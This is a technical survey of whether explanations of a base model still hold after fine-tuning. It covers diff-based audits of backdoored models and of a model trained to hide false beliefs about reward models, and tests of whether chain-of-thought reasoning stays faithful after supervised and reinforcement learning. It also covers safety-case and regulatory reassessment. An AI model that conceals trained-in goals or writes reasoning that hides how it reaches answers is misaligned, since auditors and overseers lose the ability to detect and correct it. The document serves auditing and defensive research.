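*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens, without using their activations. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. On models trained on a mix of planted facts and ordinary text, this method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part planted facts.

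They also tried Diff Mining on a Llama model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. In an earlier auditing exercise with such biases, some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. A single run of Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. For example, the token "chocolate" matches the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

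Kocher and colleagues knew the list of beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to guess the rule, and broad tokens such as "math" and "Tech" could match one of 52 beliefs by chance. The reference text also affects which tokens appear. Tokens for colours, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text. A developer should therefore include reference text in the languages and formats that the adapted model will handle.

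#### A comparison with control models

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B to compare methods based on weights, activations and outputs. Their weight-based method subtracts the base model's matrices from the adapted model's, finds the directions in which the difference can most change a layer's output, and translates these into words. It needs no test prompts. Its best version uses a separately fitted matrix to estimate how the later layers transform each direction.

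The researchers tested six backdoored models (five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways) and a variant of each, trained to behave like the base model on prompts without the trigger. In 11 of these twelve settings, the best weight-based method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten. On the unmodified backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as any other method. The activation and output methods did much worse on the variants, but the weight-based methods can miss things too, so no single method was enough. These scores are not detection rates, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real auditor would have to notice it in sixteen ranked lists per layer.

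The study's control models may be its most useful part for a developer. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another copy on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparison with these controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, a method that searches for triggers ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had found a phrase that was common in the training data, whether or not it activated a backdoor.

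A developer who has the fine-tuning data can make a similar control by having the base model answer the prompts in that data and fine-tuning a second copy of it on those answers. They can then run the same comparison on both fine-tuned models. Differences that appear in both probably come from the prompts or from further training in general. Those that appear only in the real adapted model are the ones to investigate first. The developer can write prompts that should trigger the suspected behaviour, and change the feature to see whether the behaviour changes too.

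## Does a language model's stated reasoning stay faithful after fine-tuning?

A fine-tuned language model writes new reasoning for every answer, so a developer can't reuse the base model's text. The claim that the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reflects how it reaches its answers might still hold. This claim is easier to test than the faithfulness of a heatmap, because a developer can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

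### How to test written reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four such edits. In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those people own at least four, and the model has to work out what share of the population owns at least four. It multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose the option 7.2%. The tests are:

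- **Cutting the reasoning short.** The model has to answer after only the first sentence, the first two, and so on. If it already gives its final answer at the start, it probably didn't need the rest.
- **Inserting an error.** Another model rewrites one sentence with a mistake, and the tested model continues from there. When 24% became 20%, the tested model arrived at 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.
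- **Paraphrasing.** Rewording the reasoning should leave accuracy unchanged. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may carry information that a reader can't see.
- **Filler.** A row of dots replaces the reasoning. If accuracy stays as high as it was with the reasoning, the model may be using the extra computing steps and not the text.

Each test can rule out only one way of being unfaithful. An unchanged answer after an attempt to insert an error is also ambiguous, because the rewritten text doesn't always contain a plausible mistake. Lanham and colleagues judged that it contained one at least 80% of the time.

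In a fifth test, the developer adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and picks out the cases where the model switches to C. The score is the share of these cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched for keywords in the output of several reasoning models and found the hint acknowledged in the thinking text about 87.5% of the time, but in the answers shown to users only 28.6% of the time. A developer who scores the thinking text before fine-tuning and the answer text afterwards could therefore find a large drop that fine-tuning did not cause.

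Failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and applies the filler test to cases that the hint test had classed as unfaithful.

### Working out a score

Suppose a developer collects many four-sentence chains of reasoning and cuts each one at every sentence. The table gives invented figures for how often the shortened reasoning leads to the same answer as the full reasoning:

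| Sentences kept | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 85% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Lanham and colleagues summarise such figures by the area over the curve. If straight lines join the base model's points, the average height of the curve is

(0.45 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.675

and the area above it is 1 − 0.675, or about 0.33. The same calculation gives about 0.09 for the adapted model. A higher score means that more of the answers depended on the later sentences.

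A chat model with 175 billion parameters scored 0.44 on algebra problems and 0.02 on easy school science questions. A single score for a model therefore means little unless the task is also given.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) ran an early comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions (MedQA), everyday reading comprehension (CosmosQA) or school mathematics (GSM8K). They then cut, paraphrased or replaced the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.

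After fine-tuning on MedQA or CosmosQA, Llama generally kept its answer more often when its reasoning was cut short or replaced, which means its answers depended less on that reasoning. This happened with QLoRA adapters of ranks 8, 16 and 32. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little, although GPT-4's answers already depended little on its reasoning before fine-tuning. The sizes of these effects appear only in charts.

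One of the paper's examples suggests what went wrong. Asked about a patient with a painful eye, the Llama model trained on CosmosQA repeated for ten steps that the patient had pain or blurry vision, then named a diagnosis. Nothing in those steps could have led to the diagnosis, so cutting them should not change the answer. The base model's reasoning looked much better, but it ended by favouring herpes simplex and the model then chose herpes zoster, so its explanation of that answer was already wrong before fine-tuning.

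The MedQA and CosmosQA training data contained only questions and answers, while the GSM8K data included worked steps. Training on answers alone doesn't train a model to use its reasoning, which may be why those two datasets did more harm. They also differ from GSM8K in subject, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing steps were the cause.

Other experiments suggest that supervised training on reasoning traces can make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports this improvement in a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

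### Reinforcement learning

In *RFEval* (2026), Han, Lee and Do compared public versions of two models from different stages of training. They placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. A response counts as faithful if the model never changes position without explanation, with or without the flawed argument, and if the argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. The test uses only questions on which the flawed argument opposed the model's own position, and the figures in brackets give the share of questions that qualified.

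| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3% (0.69) | 65.9% (0.42) |
| Supervised | 60.1% (0.74) | 61.4% (0.70) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% (0.54) | |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% (0.72) | 50.9% (0.73) |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered MiMo's score by 13.7 points and Olmo's by 10.5. Each model was tested on thousands of questions, so chance differences between questions can't explain drops of that size. But reinforcement learning alone hardly changed MiMo's score. Olmo's drop of 4.5 points after supervised training is hard to interpret because the test covered far more of the questions afterwards.

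The definition also counts some good behaviour as failure. A model that openly points out the planted error and returns to its original answer fails, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. So reinforcement learning could lower the score by making a model better at catching errors. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since unexplained changes of position caused most failures across the twelve models in the main experiment.

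Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning did not consistently raise or lower the faithfulness of the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, with rewards that depended on the final answer and not on the reasoning. For their main score, they cut the reasoning off at every token and measured how far the probability of the final answer was from its value with the full reasoning. This score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended below 0.1, where the model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote anything. A second score, which measures whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question, fell on 17.

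Results on the hint test are more favourable. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed Qwen3-4B and a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights through 800 steps of reinforcement learning. A second language model read the reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the second model flagged, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it cleared. Flagging 70% and clearing 90% therefore gives 0.63, while flagging every answer gives 0.

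Averaged over the two models, training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and lowered it by 0.04 after that. Training on instructions with checkable constraints raised it by 0.17 and then by another 0.03. The early gains compare the base model with the best checkpoint of the first 300 steps. They are somewhat inflated because the best of several noisy measurements is usually partly luck. The gains also depended on the data. After training on science questions, Qwen3-4B scored markedly lower on code questions.

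Xiong and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI described a similar pattern in 2025, in which early gains later levelled off or reversed. There is little other evidence about large current models. Apart from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in these before-and-after experiments have at most about 8 billion weights.

Results are less encouraging for models that take images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) finds that the share of responses whose reasoning is both correct and consistent with the answer often fell during reinforcement learning.

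### When a lower score is not a loss of honesty

In the worked example, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The adapted model might have started writing reasoning that hides how it reaches its answers, or it might have learned to solve the problems without needing to write out the steps. Similarly, someone who has memorised the multiplication tables can still explain 7 × 8 correctly, but would give the same answer if the explanation were cut short.

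Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of their eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems of controlled difficulty, models relied less on their reasoning when the problems were easier. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) adjusted this measure of how often reasoning changes the answer to account for models that favour certain answer options, such as always choosing A. The adjusted score was so closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74) that they doubted whether it measured faithfulness.

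Yu and colleagues tested the explanation directly by training separate models to answer the same tasks without any reasoning. On tasks where both faithfulness scores had ended below 0.15, these models were as accurate as the reasoning models or slightly more accurate. The low scores therefore correctly indicated that the reasoning was unnecessary. On the remaining tasks, the models trained to reason were more accurate by an average of 18 percentage points.

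Higher accuracy doesn't always lower the score, though. In the same study, both scores reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, presumably because the model had learned to solve them by reasoning. The score depends on how well the model does without its reasoning, so a developer should measure that before and after fine-tuning. Comparing the two models only on questions that neither can answer without reasoning removes much of the problem.

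The hint test can mislead in a different way, because its score can fall even when fewer answers depend on a hint the model doesn't mention. Suppose the base model follows a wrong hint on 40 of 100 questions and mentions it in 20 of those answers, for a score of 50%. The adapted model can answer more of the questions unaided, so it follows the hint on only 10 and mentions it in 3, for a score of 30%. The score has fallen, but the number of answers with an unmentioned influence has also fallen, from 20 to 7. Reporting how many answers follow the hint and how many of those mention it makes both changes visible.

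Difficulty can also shift scores on the two kinds of test in opposite directions. Xiong and colleagues found lower hint scores on harder questions, whereas Lanham and colleagues found that models relied on their reasoning more when addition problems were harder. If fine-tuning makes a task easier for a model, its hint score could rise while its measured reliance on reasoning falls.

If the adapted model no longer needs its written steps, a reviewer can't assume that they produced the answer, even if they are correct and sound sincere. The reviewer therefore can't rely on them as an explanation.

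### Can training restore the score?

Yu and colleagues trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger model before reinforcement learning, using eight tasks on which both scores were close to zero. With 64 of these examples, the main score ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them. Rewarding the model for a high faithfulness score also worked, and accuracy stayed about the same.

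Other attempts have been less successful. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning and found no measurable improvement over the base model. The reward mostly responded to whether a block of reasoning was present, whatever it contained. The image study also rewarded consistent reasoning, but the models learned shortcuts.

Even a real rise in a faithfulness score needs checking by hand. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to score higher on faithfulness tests, then read the examples that had improved most. In some, the reasoning did fit the answer better, but in others it was an after-the-fact justification, which the tests are meant to catch.

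### How much does the base model's score predict?

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they scored the same 40 tasks at the start and end of training. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.40 for the main score and 0.62 for the second score. Tasks where the model relied on its reasoning before training tended to be those where it did so afterwards, but there were many exceptions. On the main score, the old ranking accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the new one. These correlations also don't show whether scores fell overall.

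A low faithfulness score on the base model is more informative than a high one. Reinforcement learning alone rarely raised scores on tasks where they started low, so a developer who found that the base model ignored its stated reasoning should expect the same of the adapted model unless the new training data included good examples of reasoning. A high score on the base model is a reason to hope for a high score after fine-tuning, but the adapted model still needs to be tested.

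A faithfulness score from one fine-tuned model may not apply to another trained the same way. When *Why2Speak* repeated one form of training with three random seeds, the results differed more between seeds than between reward schemes. The test therefore has to be run on the exact version the developer will deploy.

In the simplest test, the developer asks the adapted model each question with and without reasoning and counts how often the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues found that this count predicted the results of their more detailed tests well, including how the tasks ranked. The more detailed tests require editing the model's reasoning, which providers of closed models often prevent. Han and colleagues tried pasting a flawed argument into the conversation instead, but the models often treated it as something the user had written.

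## What do safety standards and regulators ask for when a trained network is adapted?

In aviation, medicine and other regulated fields, a developer has to convince an outside authority that an adapted model is safe. Explanations of the base model may be part of an argument the authority has already accepted. Regulators and safety researchers have written much about retraining networks and about explaining them, but very little about explanations made before retraining. Most of what they have written is guidance, and the few binding rules are much less specific.

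### Explanations in a safety case

A developer builds a safety case by starting with one broad claim about the system's safety and dividing it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) works through an example from intensive care.

The researchers' convolutional network predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator in the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early can mean an urgent re-insertion, and removing it too late prolongs the risk of pneumonia, so the broad claim of their argument is that the predictions are timely. The network separated ready from unready patients better than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.923 against 0.827), but it is harder to interpret, so they used explanations to support parts of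 the argument.

The researchers excluded patients from the training data if their breathing tube had to be put back within 48 hours. To justify this, they trained a network with those patients included and looked at a test patient it had wrongly classified as ready to have the tube removed. They estimated how much each training example had influenced the error, and three of the 15 most harmful examples came from the excluded group.

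Another part is the claim that the network relies on clinically sensible factors. The researchers used DeepLIFT, an attribution method, and averaged its scores over the whole dataset. The patient's level of sedation scored highest, followed by the oxygen setting, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians and a published checklist supported this ranking.

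To support the claim of robustness, the researchers generated three counterfactuals for one patient, which were altered records that changed the prediction. Each altered at least five of the 25 inputs. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness for that patient and noted that many more patients would be needed. The evidence is weak even for that one patient, because the search may have missed a smaller change that would also change the prediction.

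If a second hospital fine-tunes this network on its own patients, all three pieces of evidence still describe the original weights. Jia and colleagues write that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update a model. They make no exception for small updates or frozen layers, but they give this advice in a single sentence and did not test how much the explanations would change.

The second hospital could probably keep their justification for using DeepLIFT, which they argue for separately from the claim that the ranking agrees with clinical evidence. They chose DeepLIFT because it copes with gradients that jump or vanish, which is a reason to use it on this kind of network whatever its weights are. To support the claim about clinical evidence, the hospital would need a new ranking and clinicians to review it.

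### Why retraining can void the case

Picardi and colleagues start from AMLAS, a six-stage method developed at the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components. The stages cover the component's role in the wider system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Retraining produces a new model, and the old case contains no evidence that this model meets the requirements. Developers may not be able to predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model. Under current practice, they would therefore repeat all six stages and write a new case.

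A safety case can also fail even if the weights have not changed. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier is right 87% of the time and the vehicle meets the relevant object once every ten hours, so the classifier makes a mistake about once every 77 hours. If the vehicle moves to an area where the object appears every two hours, the classifier will make a mistake about every 15 hours, and the old argument no longer holds. A monitor that counts the classifier's predictions could detect the change.

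#### Transfer assurance

Picardi and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative to starting again, which they call transfer assurance:

1. While writing the first safety case, engineers identify the conditions it depends on and build monitors for them.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess which parts of the case the change affects. They then decide how to retrain the model and what to reassess.
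3. The team retrains the model, repeats the affected AMLAS activities, and updates the case and the monitors.

Retraining isn't always necessary. The team might instead restrict where the system operates and narrow the safety case to match.

The most useful idea is to plan the retraining and the reassessment together. A developer could freeze most of a network partly because this leaves less to reassess, even if training every layer would be slightly more accurate. In the paper's example, the system has to recognise a new subclass of object, so the team gathers a small set of new data and relabels some of the old. The team has to justify how it produced the new data and labels, but it may not need to repeat its work on the historic data or the frozen parts of the network.

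The researchers haven't yet tested this proposal by freezing layers and measuring how much work that saves or which faults a partial reassessment misses. They also acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for assuring part of a retrained model, and no guidance on when to gather data, relabel it or restrict the system's use.

They also do not discuss explanations as evidence. Their reasoning extends easily to a claim about what a frozen layer computes, but not to a heatmap of the final output. Similarly, evidence that the old data is labelled correctly can stay in the case, but evidence that it represents the conditions of use may not apply to a new hospital or road network.

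#### The 2025 version of the York method

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out AMLAS in full, with a template for the argument at each stage. Their running example is a stop-sign detector. One requirement is to correctly detect a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it.

The detector starts from a network trained for an autonomous truck. The developer records in a log that the two vehicles see similar scenes, so the truck's weights should be a good starting point. The detector still has to go through all the later stages. For instance, the example's images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have, and it also has to test the detector in increasingly thick fog.

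The last stage applies again to every update. If the vehicle's computer needs a compressed version of the network, the team reruns the verification tests on that computer. The 2025 version explains in more detail how to produce new evidence, but it still gives no method for reassessing only part of a model.

None of the templates includes explanations as evidence. Paterson and colleagues also note that they mainly address models such as image classifiers, not generative ones such as large language models. A developer who wants to use SAE features or circuits in a safety case would have to write that part of the argument without a template.

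### Converting and compressing a model for an aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, studied the related problem of changing a trained network so that it can run on an aircraft's computer. The computer usually can't run a network exactly as its developers trained it, so they may have to convert it to other software, quantise its weights or remove some of them (pruning). *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) lists explainability, robustness and performance guarantees among the properties that a developer may want to preserve.

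If f is the original model and Tf is the transformed one, they distinguish conditions of decreasing strength:

- f and Tf give the same output for every input. All properties of f then carry over.
- Their outputs differ by less than ε for every input. Properties that depend on this distance then carry over with a wider margin.
- Their outputs are equal with high probability, or close on average, over the inputs expected in use.

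For example, suppose f always places another aircraft within 20 metres of its true position, and Tf's estimate never differs from f's by more than 1 metre. Then Tf always places the aircraft within 21 metres of its true position.

These conditions suit performance guarantees better than explanations, because even the strictest one concerns only outputs. If a developer swaps neurons 5 and 9 in a layer, together with all their connections, every output stays the same, but the claim that "neuron 5 detects rotor blades" becomes false because neuron 9 now detects them. Claims about neurons, features and circuits therefore also need a condition on the activations. Gradient-based heatmaps can also change completely even when the second condition is met, as the sine-wave example showed.

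Fine-tuning for a new task is meant to change the outputs, so these conditions seldom help. Of the changes Cima and colleagues consider, pruning is the most similar to fine-tuning, because developers often train a network further after removing weights. They warn that repeated pruning and training moves the model further from the original and makes the changes hard to trace.

When a property can't be carried over with enough confidence, they suggest verifying it directly on the final model. They point out that performance guarantees usually depend on the type of network, the data and the measured error, not on how training arrived at the weights. A developer could therefore seek such a guarantee for a fine-tuned model without relying on anything known about its base model. Checking the final model directly is also safer for most explanations.

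#### What the explanations are for

Cima and colleagues warn that using explanation methods without a clear purpose can create false confidence. One purpose they recommend is finding mismatches between the training data and the conditions of use. In their example, an aircraft-detection network misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a triangular part that somewhat resembles a cone.

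A fault like this is still useful to know about after fine-tuning, even though the adapted model may not have it, because the developer can test the adapted model with the same cone. An explanation of the base model that revealed no fault is much less help in designing new tests.

### How much credit EASA gives to old explanations

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* comes closest to an official answer. It tells applicants what EASA expects to require for systems that assist people or work with them as a team. It isn't law, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. EASA planned to complete its advice on how to comply partly by using an industry standard that a joint EUROCAE and SAE working group was still writing. EASA also left large language models for later issues of the guidance.

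For transfer learning, EASA asks the applicant to meet almost all the usual objectives for requirements, data, training, verification and implementation. The explainability objectives also apply, but for one of them, EXP-03, applicants should take credit for "the explainability aspects" of the base model and then complement these to account for the newly trained one. No other objective in the passage on transfer learning includes such credit.

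Under EXP-03, applicants should identify and document methods that meet the need for explanations, but it is unclear how much they can reuse from the base model. On a narrow reading, an applicant can reuse the reasons for choosing a method such as saliency maps, but has to apply the method again to the adapted model. On a broader reading, the applicant can also reuse findings about the base model and only has to add evidence about what changed.

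EASA's list of other ways to reuse an approved model gives some clues:

| Change | Who needs explanations, and why (EXP-01 and 02) | Explanation methods (EXP-03) | Confidence, monitoring and recording (EXP-04 to 09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New location, such as another airport | Earlier work can count | Applies again | Apply again |
| New function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Apply again | Applies again | Apply again |
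| New version of the training software | Earlier work can count | Applies again | Apply again |
| New onboard computer | Earlier work can count | Earlier work can count | Apply again |

New training software doesn't change the task, the data or the people who need explanations, but EXP-03 still applies again. Most of the training objectives also apply again, so the most likely reason is that the model may have new weights. This suggests that EASA wants explanations of the retrained model, not just the old reasons for choosing a method.

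The last row is harder to reconcile with Cima and colleagues' warning that preparing a model for a new computer can invalidate its properties. If the new computer needs a quantised model, a careful applicant would check the explanations again even though EASA expects no change to EXP-03.

EASA describes freezing early layers as the general practice in transfer learning, but it doesn't link the amount of credit to the number of frozen layers or set a test for whether the additional evidence is sufficient. The experiments on heatmaps, features and circuits support the narrow reading, except for claims about what the frozen layers compute.

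#### Functions left over from the base model

EASA also asks applicants to analyse which functions of the base model the new system won't use, and to prepare to deactivate them. Replacing an ImageNet output layer removes the old class scores, but the features behind them may remain. In the experiment that taught a letter-counting model to count b's, the old ability to count a's remained beneath a thin wrapper. So the loss of an old output is poor evidence that the function behind it is gone. Explanations of the base model can help developers work out which functions to look for.

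### Binding law

In the European Union, the AI Act is phasing in a requirement that providers of high-risk systems make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Roughly, a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

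The rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, are lighter. A company that fine-tunes one and counts as its provider has to document only its own modification. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company normally counts as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Few LoRA adapters would come close to that threshold.

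The Act doesn't state whether explanations of an original model can count as evidence for a modified one. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. If a bank has fine-tuned its loan model since rejecting an applicant, it would need to explain a decision it made using the earlier version, so it has reason to keep that version.

US law allows a medical device manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. Non-binding FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their likely effects.

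Neither the law on these plans nor the AI Act has a specific rule about inherited explanations, but a manufacturer could still cover them in its plan. For the ventilator network, it could promise to recompute the ranking of inputs after each retraining and have clinicians review the new ranking before release. Jia and colleagues, working from an earlier FDA proposal, consider this kind of review part of clinical validation, the check that a system's output makes medical sense for its intended use.

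### Full or proportionate reassessment?

The main argument for full reassessment is that people can't reliably tell in advance what retraining has changed. Partial reassessment depends on an impact assessment, and if that assessment misses a change, nobody tests the affected part. The chest X-ray experiment shows how easily this could happen, since DenseNet201's accuracy hardly changed while its heatmaps changed noticeably. Small updates can also accumulate, and after ten that each seemed minor, the safety case might rest largely on evidence about a model that nobody uses any more.

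Supporters of proportionate reassessment worry about cost and delay. Picardi and colleagues hope that it would let developers deploy updates sooner, which can itself improve safety. If a detector misses signs in fog and a full reassessment of the fix takes six months, the vehicles must either keep using the faulty version or stop operating in fog until the reassessment is finished. Repeating old tests on frozen layers would also add nothing.

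Much of the disagreement is about whether the developer can show that a change could not have affected a particular claim. This is often possible for frozen layers, but almost never for claims about the whole network's behaviour, however few weights have changed. It makes more sense to decide claim by claim what must be shown again than to use a rule based on the size of the update, because a small adapter can change the network's most important behaviour.

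Some explanations also take much less work to redo than others. Recomputing the ventilator network's ranking of inputs takes little effort compared with building a new safety case, so there is hardly any reason to rely on the old ranking. Renaming thousands of SAE features takes far more work, which a sound method for partial reassessment would greatly reduce. To find out what such a method misses, researchers would need to carry out a partial and a full reassessment of the same fine-tuned model and compare the faults found by each.

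## How can a developer decide what to redo?

The procedure below combines the arguments and experiments described so far with some standard statistics. It has not been validated, and nobody has yet measured which faults it misses.

1. For each item of evidence, list the layers, inputs and method that its claim depends on.
2. Mark which of these the adaptation changed.
3. If nothing changed, keep the item. If something changed but a quick test can show whether the old finding still holds, keep the item after that test. Otherwise, redo it.

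### One file, two adaptations

Suppose a network flags pneumonia on chest X-rays at one hospital, and a second hospital wants to adapt it. In this invented case, the developer's file on the base model has four items:

- An attribution audit tested whether the network relies on text markers, the letters that staff place on an X-ray. The developer painted over the markers on 300 randomly chosen X-rays, and the predicted probability of pneumonia never changed by more than 0.05.
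- A probe at layer 3 detects X-rays from portable machines, which the hospital sends for a second reading.
- A set of labels names 40 SAE features at layer 30, such as "fluid at the base of the lung".
- In a user study, 20 radiologists caught more of the network's mistakes when they could see its heatmaps.

The second hospital first trains only a new output layer on its own X-rays. Later it goes back to the base model and trains all the layers.

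| Item | Depends on | New output layer only | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker audit | Every layer, the X-rays | Redo, partly from stored activations | Redo in full |
| Probe | Layers 1–3, the X-rays, the threshold | Keep for old X-rays, check on new ones | Check on both, reset the threshold, retrain if needed |
| Feature labels | Layers 1–30, the X-rays, the SAE | Keep for old X-rays, check on new ones | Check the SAE, then every label the safety case uses |
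| User study | The heatmaps, the network's mistakes, the readers | Keep after a check | Redo, unless heatmaps and mistakes both stay similar |

In the first adaptation, the probe and the feature labels concern only frozen layers, so they carry over exactly for the old X-rays. Both still need to be checked on the second hospital's X-rays, because its machines may produce different-looking images. After the second adaptation, even the old X-rays produce new activations. The SAE may then need a little more training, as Mistral's did, and people have to check the feature labels again afterwards.

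The audit concerns the output, so both adaptations invalidate it. After the first, however, the developer may not need to rerun the network on the 300 old X-rays. Let h be the activations that enter the output layer for one X-ray, and h′ the activations after the developer paints over the marker. If the output layer has weights w, the marker changes the score by w·(h − h′). A developer who stored h and h′ for the old X-rays can audit any new output layer by computing this product. The second hospital's own X-rays still have to go through the network, because their markers may look different.

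The user study is the hardest item to classify because it depends on people as well as the network. Radiologists may have learned that a bright patch beside the heart usually means a false alarm, and an update can make that rule wrong. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) cites evidence that model updates can disrupt users' understanding of a model. If only the output layer is new, the developer can check that the heatmaps and typical mistakes are similar, then hold a short session with a few radiologists from the second hospital. If all layers were trained, the mistakes have probably changed, and the developer needs a new study to test whether heatmaps still help people catch them.

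### How much drift is normal?

Heatmaps will differ somewhat after any further training. To find out how much of the difference is random, the developer can fine-tune the base model twice on the same data with different random seeds and compare the resulting heatmaps.

Predictions for individual cases can vary widely between fine-tuning runs, even when overall accuracy is steady. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) fine-tuned the same ImageNet network on chest X-rays 50 times, changing only the order of the training data. The AUC for pneumonia varied by about 0.02 across nearly all runs. But one patient's X-ray ranked anywhere from the 48th to the 95th percentile of pneumonia risk, depending on the run. Averaged over all X-rays and findings, the gap between the highest and lowest rank was 43 percentile points.

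Heatmaps vary too, and how much depends on the method. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks. On a pneumothorax dataset, the maps' structural similarity (1 means identical) was 0.176 with SmoothGrad and 0.643 with XRAI. XRAI's maps also stayed fairly similar when the researchers randomised the whole network, so XRAI may look consistent partly because it responds too little to the weights.

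A developer can't simply reuse such figures from other models. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of four chest X-ray models with three more seeds each. The standard deviation of AUC was at most 0.001 for two models and 0.014 for another. Networks trained from scratch with different starting weights are also a poor baseline, because fine-tuning runs start from the same weights. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally agreed least about which inputs mattered most. On images, the source of randomness made less difference.

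The baseline should be low for the hospital's first adaptation, which adds a single linear output layer. Trained with the usual loss and a small penalty on large weights, this layer has one best solution, so two runs that train long enough should almost coincide. Slightly larger additions can also be fairly stable. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) trained a small network on top of frozen image models ten times, with different seeds and different splits of the data. The heatmaps were typically similar across the ten versions of one architecture, though not for every architecture.

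#### Comparing the two kinds of drift

It is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning changed nothing important if the base-to-adapted drift is no larger than the seed-to-seed drift. That rule is too lenient. Let m₀ be the base model's heatmap for an X-ray, m₁ and m₂ the heatmaps from two fine-tuning runs, and s the difference between m₀ and the average heatmap over all possible runs. If σ² is the average squared distance of a single run from that average heatmap, then on average

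‖m₁ − m₂‖² = 2σ²

‖m₁ − m₀‖² = ‖s‖² + σ²

The seed-to-seed comparison includes randomness from two runs, while the base-to-adapted comparison includes randomness from only one. The developer should therefore subtract half the average squared distance between the two runs from the average squared distance between the base and adapted models. If these distances, averaged over many X-rays, are 8 and 10, the result is 10 − 8/2 = 6, so 6 of the 10 units of drift come from what fine-tuning consistently changes.

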